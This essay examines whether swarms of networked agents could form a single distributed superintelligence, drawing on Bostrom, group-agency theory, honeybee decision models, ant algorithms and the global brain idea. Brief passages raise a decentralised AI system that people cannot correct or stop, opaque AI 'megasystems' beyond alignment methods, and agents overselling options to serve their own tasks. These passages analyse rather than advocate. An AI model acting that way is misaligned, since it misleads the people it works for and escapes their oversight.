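# Networked swarms of intelligent agents and the prospect of a single distributed superintelligence

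## What it would mean for many agents to be one superintelligence

A networked swarm of intelligent agents is a group of separate systems that work at the same time, exchange information and affect one another's work. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that such a group could amount to a single superintelligence, present in many places at once, if it were large enough and its members shared their knowledge closely enough. The superintelligence would consist of fairly ordinary agents and the connections between them, just as a company consists of its employees and their habits of reporting to one another, so nobody would have to build one enormous mind. In an older version of the idea, the global brain, the superintelligence would consist of the internet and everyone on it.

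An agent here is a system that perceives, decides and acts toward a goal. Most agents in current research are language models (programs that read and write text) that work through a task in steps and use tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A swarm is many agents that work at the same time and affect one another, with or without a leader. *Swarm intelligence* has a narrower meaning, which is problem solving that arises when many members follow local rules and no member directs the whole. So a team of language models under a manager is a swarm, but it does not display swarm intelligence.

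The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. A chess engine, however strong, does not qualify because it excels in only one domain. Both definitions also require an intellect, and it is far from obvious that a crowd of agents is a single intellect.

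### Speed, quality and number

In his book, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, roughly as people can do things that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system.

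The last clause is hard to satisfy because some existing cognitive systems are groups. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critical study of how people talk about general intelligence in machines, points out that Bostrom counts firms, academic communities, countries and even humankind as a whole among the collectives that can raise intelligence. Collective intelligence is therefore common, but AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* notes that Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any human group today.

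A collective can improve by adding members or by organising its existing ones better. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, explains that the collective form suits tasks with parts that different members can do in parallel. The other two forms suit other tasks, so the three differ in what Bostrom calls their direct reach, but their indirect reach is the same because each could eventually produce the others. For instance, a collective good enough at AI research could design a quality superintelligence and give it the problems that the collective could not split up.

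The guide also argues that adding more agents is less useful than making one agent faster. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. A collective needs a task that can be divided, must spend resources on communication between its parts, and doesn't make any single part faster. A comparable speed intelligence should therefore do anything a collective can do at least as well. One possible exception is that groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches, but the guide responds that a single fast system could also try different approaches one after another.

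This comparison seems right in principle, but it matters less in practice than it might appear to. Ten times the machinery is enough to run ten copies of a program, but making one copy run ten times faster may be impossible at any price.

Adding more agents may also achieve less than expected, though. In the discussion under the guide, one commenter claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, so that the total hardly depended on how many scientists were at work. The commenter blamed organisation, arguing that science produces more than scientists can notice and that attention goes to the few who already have it. A physicist with experience of graphene replied that the first prize-winning experiment there was fairly simple and each later one was much harder, which would produce the same decline without any failure of organisation.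 The commenter did not post the measurements behind the claimed decline. Another participant knew of no readily available evidence that would separate the two explanations. The commenter disagreed, arguing that scientists gain fame in proportion to the fame they already have, and that this pattern leaves little for harder problems to explain. If organisation is the bottleneck, a swarm of software agents that shares knowledge better than scientists do could gain enormously, but if the problems themselves get harder, it would face the same decline.

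### From many minds to one

Nick Bostrom suggests that as the parts of a collective intelligence become more closely integrated, the collective may at some point become a unified intellect, one large mind in place of many small ones. In a passage from his book quoted on organism.earth, he wonders whether the internet could go from being the backbone of a "loosely integrated collective superintelligence" to housing "an emerging unified super-intellect".

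The suggestion is plausible but hard to make precise. Integration could mean faster messages, a common memory, identical goals, or all of these to some degree, and it is unclear how much of any of them would be enough. The suggestion does explain why people take the idea of many agents being one superintelligence more seriously for software than for human organisations. Human groups are relatively loosely integrated because people cannot copy their memories or motives into a colleague. *Superintelligence 5* lists advantages of digital minds from Bostrom's chapter, including that they can be duplicated at will, that the duplicates would therefore have well-aligned goals, and that some kinds could share memories directly.

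The more recent *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, sets aside the question of unity and concentrates on performance. It is about how AI might develop after artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system about as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks. The next step could be artificial superintelligence (ASI), which the report defines by comparison with organisations so that it clearly exceeds anything people can do together. An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. It must do this on virtually all tasks of human interest, which excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold, systems that are superhuman at the game of Go and at predicting the shapes of proteins.

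The imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010. Without this limit, the standard would rise as tools improved, and in the extreme case the experts could pass any test by building an ASI and giving it the problem.

By this standard, a single ASI may consist of millions of instances (running copies of a model) that interact with the world in parallel. Genewein and colleagues say they set the standard so high partly to avoid having to distinguish precisely between individuals and collectives. That choice is sensible for forecasting capabilities. It also means that a tightly unified mind and an economy of agents often in conflict would both qualify if their results were good enough.

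Multi-agent collectives are one of four proposed pathways to ASI. The others are more computing power, data and larger models; a new kind of algorithm; and AI that improves AI. The collective might have a designer, or it might arise by itself from a market in AI services. Its organisation could be central or dispersed. Human organisations have deep hierarchies because managers can listen to only so many people, but a chief executive that was itself an AGI could, fairly literally, talk to every employee. In a dispersed collective, agents would trade with one another and coordinate through prices and auctions. A related proposal, patchwork AGI, applies the same idea to AGI rather than ASI. In it, a network of narrower agents would have a general intelligence that no single agent has.

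The DeepMind team find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level instances, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would be a step from AGI to ASI. That is persuasive, but it relies on speed as well as number, so it does not show what number alone can do. The team are more cautious about that. Human groups gain both from dividing up the work and from the variety that specialists bring. Today's AI collectives often gain from dividing up the work, but their specialisation is frequently superficial, a matter of giving the same model different instructions. The team call it an open research question whether a group of near-identical language models can gain from variety, and they describe emergence in systems of many agents as poorly understood.

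### When a group is an agent

The pathway's name, "group agent formation", comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose book *Group Agency* appeared in 2011. A group agent is a group that has its own beliefs and aims and acts on them as a single agent would. Their usual examples are companies, courts, churches, universities and states.

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions that anything must meet to be an agent. It must have states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals. It must also be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. In List's example, a person walks to the kitchen because they believe there is tea there and want to drink some. Pauer-Studer (2014) calls the account "functionalist",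 meaning that agency depends on how a system turns such states into action, whatever the system is made of. An agent could therefore, in principle, be made of neurons, employees or computer programs.

List argues for taking a company's beliefs and intentions literally, rather than reading "Microsoft intends to raise profits" as shorthand for what its managers intend. He reasons that if the best explanation of a thing's behaviour has to attribute some property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property. Economists explain what firms do by treating each firm as a single agent with goals, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. List calls the justification provisional because it is only as good as the social science behind it.

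On List's account, the pedestrians on a street at some moment are not a group agent, because treating them as one does not improve anyone's predictions. Cooperation is not enough either. When workers strike or villagers provide a common good together, they may share an intention and achieve something none of them could have achieved alone, but for List the agents are still the individual people. A party with bitter internal feuds, however, remains a group agent as long as treating it as one is indispensable for explaining what it does. An impressive joint result or disagreement among the members therefore settles little about whether a swarm is one agent.

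### The discursive dilemma

A group of sensible members can still have views that are not sensible. List and Pettit show this in their best-known argument, which needs only three members and two propositions, P and Q. The members vote on P, on Q, and on whether both are true.

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | yes | yes | yes |
| Member B | yes | no | no |
| Member C | no | yes | no |
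| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's row is consistent. A accepts both propositions and so accepts the pair, while B and C each reject one and so reject the pair. The bottom row is inconsistent because the group accepts P, accepts Q, and denies that both hold. This inconsistency comes from the voting rule, not from a mistake by any member. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

Pettit's essay *Groups with Minds of Their Own* describes a case where three judges must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the accused was forced to confess. One judge finds inadmissible evidence but no forced confession, another finds the reverse, and the third finds neither. Two of the three therefore favor a retrial, but a majority rejects each ground for it. The defendant gets a retrial if the judges vote on the outcome, but not if they vote on each ground and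 derive the outcome from those votes.

Larger groups are no safer. Suppose ten members consider ten propositions, and each doubts a different one. Every proposition passes by nine votes to one, but no member believes all ten. A team checking a long proof or a large program is in a similar position, because the whole is sound only if every part is.

A cleverer voting system does not help either, if it meets the conditions of a theorem that List and Pettit proved in 2002. The theorem covers rules that accept any combination of consistent views from the members, give every member equal weight, and settle each proposition in the same way, based only on the members' views on that proposition. No such rule always gives the group a complete and consistent set of views.

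A group that wants one coherent view therefore has to give up either equality among its members or separate votes on every proposition. It can let one member decide, as a team does when it appoints a coordinator. Or it can vote only on P and on Q, then deduce the rest from the results. In the table above, that second procedure commits the group to "P and Q", which two of its three members reject. The group now has an opinion that most of its members don't share, and this is the sense in which List and Pettit think a group can have a mind of its own. Without a procedure for combining its members' opinions, there is no fact about what the group thinks.

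Critics reply that treating a group as having a mind can hide what its members are doing. Suppose member B, who rejects "P and Q", knows that the group will vote on P and Q separately. B believes P, but by voting against it B can get P rejected by two to one, so that the group also rejects "P and Q". Anyone who models the group as a single thinker will conclude that it disbelieves P and look for a reason in the evidence, when the reason is B's tactical vote. The objection shows that a procedure gives the group a faithful view only if members report what they actually think, but it does not show that group agents are unreal.

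Copies of one model could have the same aims, and so no motive for tactics, but they would still face the dilemma. The dilemma is about beliefs, and members with identical aims can fill in the table exactly as above if each has read different documents. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom is willing to count a world of individuals who have all come to accept the same values as a single "agency" in a broad sense. Under List's conditions, common values would supply the group's goals, but the group would still need some way to form beliefs and act on them.

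### What to ask of a swarm

If even identical agents can disagree when they have different evidence, then how they share evidence matters a great deal. They can send one another messages, which take effort to write and to read. They can use a shared store, such as a board, file system or database, that every agent can read and write and that serves as the group's memory. Agents built on the same model can also copy weights, the numbers that hold what a trained model has learned, so that the others gain what one agent has learned without anyone having to explain it.

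Whether a particular swarm is anything like a single superintelligence then comes down to three questions, and one can put them to a swarm of bees as well as to a team of language models:

1. Can the group do what no member could?
2. How does what one member learns reach the others?
3. Does the group act on one set of aims?

The first question can be read loosely or strictly. Ten agents that finish in a day what one would finish in ten days have saved time, but a result that no single member would ever have reached is more interesting. A group can also do well on one question and badly on another. A stock market does things that no trader could do, yet it has no aims that all the traders share. A thousand identical programs that never communicate may all have the same goal, while none of them learns anything from the rest. Even a group that does well on all three questions could fall far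 short of superintelligence, which also requires very high performance across nearly every domain.

Sceptics have three main objections. The coordination objection is that the time and computation a group spends keeping its members consistent may grow faster than the useful work new members add. The fragmentation objection is that a large or widely scattered group may split into parts with different information or different aims, and so stop being one agent. The control objection is that people may be unable to correct or stop a system that does not make its decisions in any one place.

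## How a honeybee swarm makes one decision

In late spring or early summer, a crowded honeybee colony splits. The old queen leaves with about half the workers, and they cluster on a nearby branch. Over the next few days they have to agree on a hollow tree to live in. They cannot divide between two trees because they have only one queen. No bee directs the choice, so this is swarm intelligence in the narrow sense.

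In the 1950s, the German zoologist Martin Lindauer discovered that bees on the surface of a swarm advertise nest sites to one another. Since the 1990s, Thomas Seeley, a biologist at Cornell University, and several colleagues have worked out how this advertising leads to a decision. Seeley, Kirk Visscher and Kevin Passino describe the process in a 2006 article in American Scientist.

### From search to take-off

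A swarm can contain 10,000 bees, but only a few hundred of them, the scouts, take part in the decision. The rest sit still and save energy. The scouts search separately and between them find a dozen or more cavities. A good cavity holds more than 20 litres and has a small entrance several metres above the ground. A scout who finds an acceptable site returns and performs a waggle dance. She runs forward shaking her abdomen, circles back and starts again. The angle of the run shows the direction of the site, and how long the run lasts shows the distance.

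The number of these circuits depends on the quality of the site. A scout back from a first-rate cavity may perform 100 or more, and one from a mediocre cavity only a dozen or so. Each scout then revisits her site several times and dances after each visit, performing about 15 fewer circuits each time. This steady decline exaggerates the difference between sites. If one scout starts at 90 circuits and another at 30, the first performs 315 in total (90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15) and the second 45 (30 + 15), so the first performs seven times as many circuits overall despite starting with only three times as many.

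A dance tells other scouts where to look, but each scout inspects the cavity herself and dances for it only if she also finds it good, so one bee's mistake does not spread far. List (2009), whose conditions for agency came up earlier, studied the swarm with colleagues as a case of information pooling combined with communication.

A honeybee swarm prepares to leave for a new home once a quorum of scouts is present at one site, and agreement among the dancers is neither necessary nor sufficient. Seeley and Visscher (2003), in *Choosing a home*, tested this with swarms of about 7,500 bees on Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine, which has so few trees that the scouts had to consider the researchers' nest boxes. Scouts start the departure by "piping", a vibration that prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. Piping began when 10 to 15 or more bees were at one of the boxes.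 Scouts spend most of their time back at the swarm, so 15 bees in view at once means that about 150 are visiting. In one swarm, piping began twice while the dancers were almost evenly divided.

Another experiment in the American Scientist article supports this. The researchers put five identical boxes side by side, so that visitors to the site spread out and no box filled up quickly. Four swarms took 442 minutes on average to leave, compared with 196 minutes with only one box.

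Agreement among the scouts matters for the flight. The bees usually take an hour or more to warm up, which is normally long enough for scouts to stop dancing for other sites. Occasionally the swarm takes off while its scouts are still divided. It then cannot fly away, and has to settle again and continue deliberating.

The swarm usually chooses well. In *Nest-site selection in honey bees*, Seeley and Buhrman (2001) offered swarms four 15-litre boxes and one 40-litre box. The swarms chose the large box in four out of five trials, although scouts never found it first. Five trials are not many, but random choice would do this well less than one time in a hundred. Seeley and Buhrman treat such tests as a way to find out how far a swarm is a "supraorganismal entity", roughly an organism made of organisms. According to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective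 Intelligence in Human Teams*, most bees never visit any site and most of those that do visit only one, so the swarm compares sites that hardly any of its members have compared. A single scout with enough time might manage the same comparison, though, so the swarm's advantage is closer to saving time than to achieving something no member could.

### Bees that silence other bees

Support for the losing sites collapses partly because scouts lose interest by themselves, but Seeley and five colleagues (2011) found that scouts also stop one another from dancing. A scout butts a dancer with her head and gives off a vibration lasting about a fifth of a second. One of these stop signals usually has no immediate effect, but they add up, and dancers quit on average 36 seconds after the first.

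The researchers gave two swarms, one at a time, a choice between two identical boxes to find out which scouts were stopping which dancers. They painted visitors to one box pink and visitors to the other yellow, filmed the dances, and held a microphone near the dancers to record the signals. Before the decision, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts for the other box and only 24 from scouts for their own. Once piping had begun, they received 185 from scouts for the other box and 210 from scouts for their own, about what one would expect if scouts signalled dancers regardless of which box they supported. At that stage the signals probably serve to end all recruitment, so that the scouts are at home when the swarm leaves.

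If the early stop signals are for suppressing rivals, they should be rarer when there is no rival. When the researchers gave two more swarms only one box, 26% of the dancers received a stop signal before the decision, compared with 66% when there were two boxes.

Four swarms is a small sample, and nobody tested what happens when the signals are blocked. The evidence that the signals end dances comes from their timing. In 109 dances on three other swarms, the signals bunched towards the end, even in long dances, which would be odd if signals and dances coincided only by chance. The argument that targeting rivals helps the whole swarm depends on a mathematical model.

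### Why a tie breaks

Reina, Marshall and colleagues (2016), in *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees*, give this model for any number of sites. For two equally good sites it reduces to two equations. Let *x* and *y* be the shares of scouts committed to each site, and let *u* = 1 − *x* − *y* be the share committed to neither. Then

d*x*/d*t* = γ*u* − α*x* + ρ*ux* − σ*xy*

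d*y*/d*t* = γ*u* − α*y* + ρ*uy* − σ*xy*

The left-hand side is the rate at which support for a site changes. On the right, the first term counts scouts that discover the site on their own, and the second counts supporters that give up. The third counts recruits and is a product because recruitment takes both a dancer and an uncommitted scout. The last counts supporters that return to the uncommitted pool after receiving stop signals from the other site's supporters.

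Stop signals can break a tie even though the last term is the same in both equations, because losing the same number of scouts shrinks the smaller side by a larger proportion. Suppose 30 scouts support one site, 20 support the other, and each side loses 10. The ratio rises from 3:2 to 2:1, and the dancers have 20 more uncommitted scouts to recruit.

Subtracting the second equation from the first makes this precise:

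d(*x* − *y*)/d*t* = (ρ*u* − α)(*x* − *y*)

A small lead grows if ρ*u* is greater than α, meaning supporters recruit faster than they give up. Without stop signals, recruitment drains the uncommitted pool until ρ*u* no longer exceeds α, and any lead shrinks back to a tie. Stop signals keep the pool full, and the tie becomes unstable once their strength σ exceeds 4αγρ/(ρ − α)², provided recruitment is stronger than abandonment. If scouts stopped dancers indiscriminately, the larger side would suffer more from its own members' signals, and Seeley and colleagues found that the deadlock would remain.

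The threshold also depends on how good the sites are. In *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013) assume that discovery and recruitment rise in proportion to a site's value *v* and that abandonment falls as 1/*v*. The threshold is then 4*v*³/(*v*² − 1)², which is about 3.6 for two sites of value 2 and about 0.9 for two sites of value 5. At a fixed level of signalling, a swarm would therefore quickly pick one of two good sites at random but stay undecided between two poor ones, which would leave some scouts free to find a better site. If they found none, the swarm could signal more and settle for a poor site before its energy ran out. This strategy comes from the model, and nobody has shown that bees raise their signalling in this way.

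Reina and colleagues found that the amount of signalling needed to break a tie grows with the square of the number of equally good sites, but that too much signalling can let an inferior site win. Bees rarely have to choose among many equally good sites, but a group of software agents might have dozens of equally plausible plans, and it would then have a version of this coordination problem.

Seeley and colleagues also note that this process closely resembles models of decisions in the brain, in which groups of neurons collect evidence for different options and inhibit one another until one group crosses a threshold. I don't expect the resemblance to convince a sceptic that a swarm is a mind, but it shows that a group can reach one decision without a single decision-maker.

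### How large a quorum

The size of the quorum determines how much support a site needs before the swarm commits to it. Seeley, Visscher and Passino simulated swarms with different quorums and found that small ones gave fast but often poor decisions, while large ones gave slower and better decisions. With a small quorum, a mediocre site that scouts find early can win before a better site has had time to attract visitors. But waiting uses up the honey the swarm brought along to live on. The best compromise in the simulation was a quorum of 15 to 20 bees, close to the 10 to 20 at which real scouts start to prepare for take-off.

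The rate at which dancing declines involves a similar compromise. When the simulated scouts reduced their dancing too quickly, the swarm struggled to reach a quorum at any site. When they reduced it too slowly, two sites often reached a quorum and the decision split.

### From insects to algorithms

Engineers have used the bees' method for artificial agents. In *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making*, Reina, Valentini and colleagues (2015) give each agent a simple program. The agent is either uncommitted or committed to one option, and at every time step it may discover an option, abandon one, follow a recruiter or obey a stop signal. In the simplest version, the probability of each change is the matching rate in the equations for the group's behaviour, multiplied by the length of the time step. A designer can therefore decide how the group should behave and then calculate what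 each agent has to do.

The equations assume that any agent can meet any other, which is unrealistic for a large network. *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees* (Gray, Franci and colleagues, 2017) presents a related model in which agents observe only their neighbours. It proves that such a group can still leave a deadlock if every agent can influence every other, directly or indirectly, and the agents give one another's opinions enough weight.

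A better-known algorithm, ant colony optimization, dates from the early 1990s and is modeled on ants. Many ants leave a chemical called pheromone where they walk and prefer paths that have more of it. *Ant Colony Optimization* (Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle, 2006) describes an experiment in which two bridges, one much longer than the other, connected a nest to food. Ants that happened to take the short bridge got back first, so that bridge gained pheromone earlier and attracted more ants.

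In the algorithm, a simulated ant chooses path *i* with probability

P(*i*) = τᵢᵃηᵢᵇ / (τ₁ᵃη₁ᵇ + τ₂ᵃη₂ᵇ + …)

where τ is the amount of pheromone on a path, η is one divided by the path's length, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how much each of these counts. The sum below the line covers every path open to the ant. After each round a fixed share of all pheromone evaporates, and every ant adds an amount to its path that is inversely proportional to the length of its route.

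Suppose that there is a short path of length 1 and a long path of length 2, each with 10 units of pheromone, and that 20 ants set out in each round. Let *a* be 1 and *b* be 0, so that the ants go by pheromone alone. Half the pheromone evaporates per round, and an ant adds 1 unit to the short path or half a unit to the long one. In the first round the ants split evenly. The short path keeps 5 units and gains 10, while the long path keeps 5 and gains 5. The chance of choosing the short path is now 15/25, or 60%. With ants rounded to whole numbers, three rounds go as follows:

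| Round | Chance of short path | Ants on short, long | Pheromone afterwards on short, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10, 10 | 15, 10 |
| 2 | 60% | 12, 8 | 19.5, 9 |
| 3 | 68% | 14, 6 | 23.75, 7.5 |

In the fourth round the chance is 76%. No ant has compared the two paths or sent a message to another ant. The pheromone, which all the ants share, stores the comparison.

The method can also go wrong, because early chance choices are reinforced. When the two bridges are equally long, a colony ends up on one of them at random, which does no harm. In a harder problem, such as finding the shortest tour of many cities, the simulated ants may settle on a poor route. One variant therefore sets a minimum and maximum pheromone level for every path, so that no option disappears completely. Mathematicians have proved that this variant eventually finds a best solution, but the proof doesn't establish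 how long it will take.

### Linked conversations among people

Louis Rosenberg has tried to bring swarm intelligence to human groups with a method that his company, Unanimous AI, sells. He presents the result as a possible route to "collective superintelligence". The method is based on a school of fish rather than a swarm of bees. Each fish reacts only to its neighbours, but the neighbourhoods overlap, so information crosses the whole school quickly.

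People converse best in groups of four to seven, so the software divides a large group into small chat rooms, each with a language model. The model picks out the main points of the conversation and passes them to the models in other rooms, which add them to the conversation there as ordinary remarks. The software also estimates from the chat how strongly people favour each option, and the option with the most support becomes the group's answer.

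*Towards Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, an IQ test made of visual patterns with a missing piece. Groups of about 35 people, split into seven rooms of five, had four minutes per question and got 80.5% right. A separate set of 35 people who worked alone averaged 45.7%, and none did as well as the average group. On a scale where the average person in the study has an IQ of 100, the groups scored 128.

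Simple voting also improves on individuals, so the researchers simulated it. They repeatedly drew answers at random from the people who had worked alone, sorted them into small groups, and took the most popular answer in each group and then across groups. This gave 64.1%, or an IQ of 115. The linked groups clearly did better, but the simulation leaves out all conversation, even within a room. In a puzzle like this, one person can often see the answer and explain it to the other four, so ordinary discussion might account for much of the difference. Running the same rooms without the links would test this.

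The other evidence has similar gaps. In an earlier study, 245 people in 47 rooms estimated the number of gumballs in a jar, and their error was half that of an ordinary survey average, but the study used only one jar. In a Carnegie Mellon University study, groups of 25 made 30% more contributions than in a normal chat room, but this measures participation, not accuracy. Three of the IQ study's four authors work for Unanimous AI, so a replication by people with no stake in the product would be much stronger evidence.

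Even taken at face value, these results fall far short of superintelligence. A score of 128 is at the 97th percentile, so about three people in a hundred would do as well alone. The test also covers only one narrow kind of reasoning. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the method could connect thousands or millions of people, but tests on groups of 35 cannot show whether larger groups would be smarter.

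### One interest and one question

While choosing a home, a bee swarm comes close to being a group agent. It has an aim, forms something like a view about which site is best, and acts on that view. But this depends on two conditions that many other groups do not meet.

The first is a common interest. The workers travel with their mother, the queen, and rarely reproduce, so their genes survive mainly through her offspring. A scout gains nothing if the swarm moves to her site when another is better, so she has no reason to exaggerate. Reina and colleagues, in the 2016 paper on nest choice, point out that one can look for the mechanism that gives the best group decision when the members' interests align, whereas other groups may have conflicts of interest.

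If each scout were rewarded whenever the swarm chose her site, her best strategy would be to dance at full strength for it, however poor it was, and to butt every rival dancer she met. The same rules would then select the site with the most persistent supporters instead of the best one. Software agents with separate tasks can have the same incentive. If one agent is told to cut costs and another to speed up deliveries, each has a reason to oversell the supplier that suits its task. Even copies of one model can come into conflict this way.

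The second condition is that the swarm has one question to answer, and every bee has to accept the same answer. Foraging doesn't require this, since a colony often does better to collect food from several sources at once. *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size* explains that a forager that encounters an attack at a food source returns and gives stop signals to dancers advertising that same source, warning them about a place it knows. In nest choice, stop signals mostly go to supporters of a different site.

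Agents writing a large program together have to answer thousands of questions, and the answers have to be compatible. A quorum could settle each question separately, but because of the discursive dilemma, the answers might contradict one another. Agents with separate tasks may not even be considering the same options, in which case no quorum can form.

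## The global brain hypothesis and a social network of AI agents

The global brain hypothesis holds that people and computers could become a single planetary intelligence as communication ties them more closely together, despite their very different needs. This is a bolder claim than saying that a bee swarm can act as one, which it can do because all its members need the same home.

The French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin gave an early version of this idea. He believed a layer of shared thought, the noosphere, was forming around the Earth on top of the layer of living things. Vidal (2021), in *Teilhard’s Formation of the Noosphere*, reprints and comments on the 1947 essay in which Teilhard describes radio, television and early computers as parts of a "Brain of brains". Teilhard thought linked minds already did things no single mind could, such as developing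 the idea of the atom, but he conceded that no superhuman centre of consciousness had appeared.

H. G. Wells proposed a more practical plan in 1938. His "World Brain" was a permanent encyclopaedia that a large staff would keep up to date and anyone could consult. *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (Heylighen, 2012) quotes Wells's hope that this shared knowledge would give humanity a common purpose and dissolve conflict.

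In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. One was that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". He thought progress with the internet might lead to superhuman intelligence before anything else on his list of ways to amplify human intelligence. He did not explain what would have to happen inside a network for it to wake up.

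### Heylighen's mechanism

Francis Heylighen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, has spent decades trying to fill that gap. His global brain consists of all people, their computers and stores of knowledge, and the links between them. Heylighen (2013) predicts in *Return to Eden?* that superintelligence will be distributed across this network rather than contained in one AI system, probably within a few decades.

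Heylighen thinks the emergence of a global brain depends on how the network learns, rather than on size alone. Some earlier writers expected a new level of organisation to emerge as the world's population approached 10 billion, which they took to be the number of neurons in a brain. Heylighen calls this a coarse analogy and points out that the accepted figure for neurons is nearer 100 billion.

In a brain, the connection between two neurons grows stronger when they are active in close succession. *The Global Brain as a New Utopia* (Heylighen, 2002) describes a similar rule that Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen designed for web pages in 1996. If a reader opens two pages within a short time, the system strengthens the link between them, or creates one if none exists. Each page shows only the links above a minimum strength, so links that few people use eventually disappear.

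Suppose a link becomes visible when its weight reaches 10, and each reader adds 1. After ten readers go from a page about bees to one about pollination and then to one about orchids, the bees page shows a direct link to orchids, without an editor having to decide that the two belong together. The eleventh reader can skip the pollination page.

A program can also use these weights to find relevant pages, by a process called spreading activation. It gives a score to the pages that match a reader's interests and passes the score along the links in proportion to their weights. Suppose the page about bees starts with 1 and passes 0.6 to pollination and 0.2 to honey. If both of those pages pass half their score to orchids, orchids gets 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, which is twice the score of honey. The program would therefore recommend the orchids page even if the reader had never searched for orchids.

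People also coordinate through the traces they leave in a shared medium, much as ants do with pheromones. This is called stigmergy, and Heylighen's main example is Wikipedia, where a half-finished article prompts the next reader to correct or extend it. Editors can therefore build on one another's work without having met.

A later paper, *Challenge Propagation* (2014), combines these ideas. A challenge is a problem or opportunity that prompts an agent to act. An agent usually deals with only part of a challenge, and the rest passes to others, either as a trace in a shared medium or along links that have grown stronger because earlier challenges sent that way were handled well. For example, one user of a free program might report a crash, another might find the faulty line of code, and a third might repair it, together solving a problem that perhaps none of them could have solved alone.

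This is a credible account of how a network can get work done without a manager, but it is less convincing as an account of a mind. Heylighen himself wrote that Wikipedia was approaching the world memory Wells had imagined but was still far from an active, autonomous global brain.

### Whose aims would it have?

Nothing in this mechanism gives the network a goal of its own, but Heylighen argues that its users' aims are enough. *The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) treats the market as a control system distributed across society, and his 2002 essay illustrates how that might work for transport. In that example, software agents tell the system where travellers want to go and what they will pay, and the system sends vans where the demand is. The price of each route includes a charge for pollution so that the result is also good for society.

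In that example, however, the government decides to tax some journeys and subsidise others. The collective aim comes from an existing institution with its own decision-making procedure, and the network only carries it out. By List's conditions for agency, the government looks like a group agent and the transport system like its tool.

Another objection is that nothing pushes a network of people towards coherence. Evolution has occasionally merged competing individuals into a unified whole, as when single cells became animals, but such transitions are rare because free riders can profit from the others without contributing. Heylighen and the social scientist Donald Campbell replied that culture restrains free riders. In a closely connected group the majority tends to impose its views on the minority, and a free rider is usually a minority of one. Groups whose rules favour cooperation then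 outcompete the rest, and better communication lets cooperation spread to larger groups.

Competition between groups could explain large alliances more easily than a united world, because a planetary society has no rivals to outcompete.

Heylighen has a better reply for knowledge, which is not used up when it is shared. People who contribute to the web also often gain feedback and a reputation, so they have little reason to free-ride. But reading uses up attention, as he acknowledges elsewhere, and anyone can profit by flooding a network with messages that waste it.

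The pressure to conform could also polarize a network. Heylighen expects a universal channel of communication to reduce misunderstanding and make global consensus easier. Conformity should produce one common view if everyone talks to everyone, but two views, each more uniform than before, if people mostly talk within two camps. A faster network does not determine which of these patterns people follow. Links that strengthen with use might deepen a split, because readers who never visit the other camp's pages never strengthen the links to them.

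Critics have also worried that people would lose their individuality, like the Borg, the cyborgs in *Star Trek* who all think alike. Heylighen replies that a global brain would need diversity, since a billion people who made identical choices would be no smarter than one. Its members would have to share only a few rules, and good rules can increase freedom, as traffic rules do by keeping the roads usable. This is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with his answer on free riders, which relies on conformity in beliefs and ideas as well as rules of conduct. That conformity could reduce the diversity that he says makes the network intelligent.

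Heylighen argues that the global brain could not disobey people, because it would cease to exist if they stopped using it. This is true of people collectively, but one person who leaves the internet loses a great deal without affecting the global brain. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) thinks that many people are already becoming nodes in a global brain, and worries that AI services from different companies may organise themselves into opaque "megasystems" that the usual methods of AI alignment would miss. Heylighen is optimistic, but even *Return to Eden?* warns of cascading failures in a tightly connected network and of "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality.

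### A network without people

Heylighen's arguments are hard to test on the internet as a whole, because people had institutions, friendships and shared projects long before the web. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, was in some ways a cleaner test. It worked like Reddit, and agents posted, commented and voted in topic-based communities. Officially, people could only watch. According to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), some observers saw it as a possible "liftoff" moment for AI agents.

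Most of the agents were used mainly for other work, such as personal assistance or programming, and took part in the network on the side. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports homepage figures of 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted only about 185,000 active agents in a dataset of more than 4 million posts.

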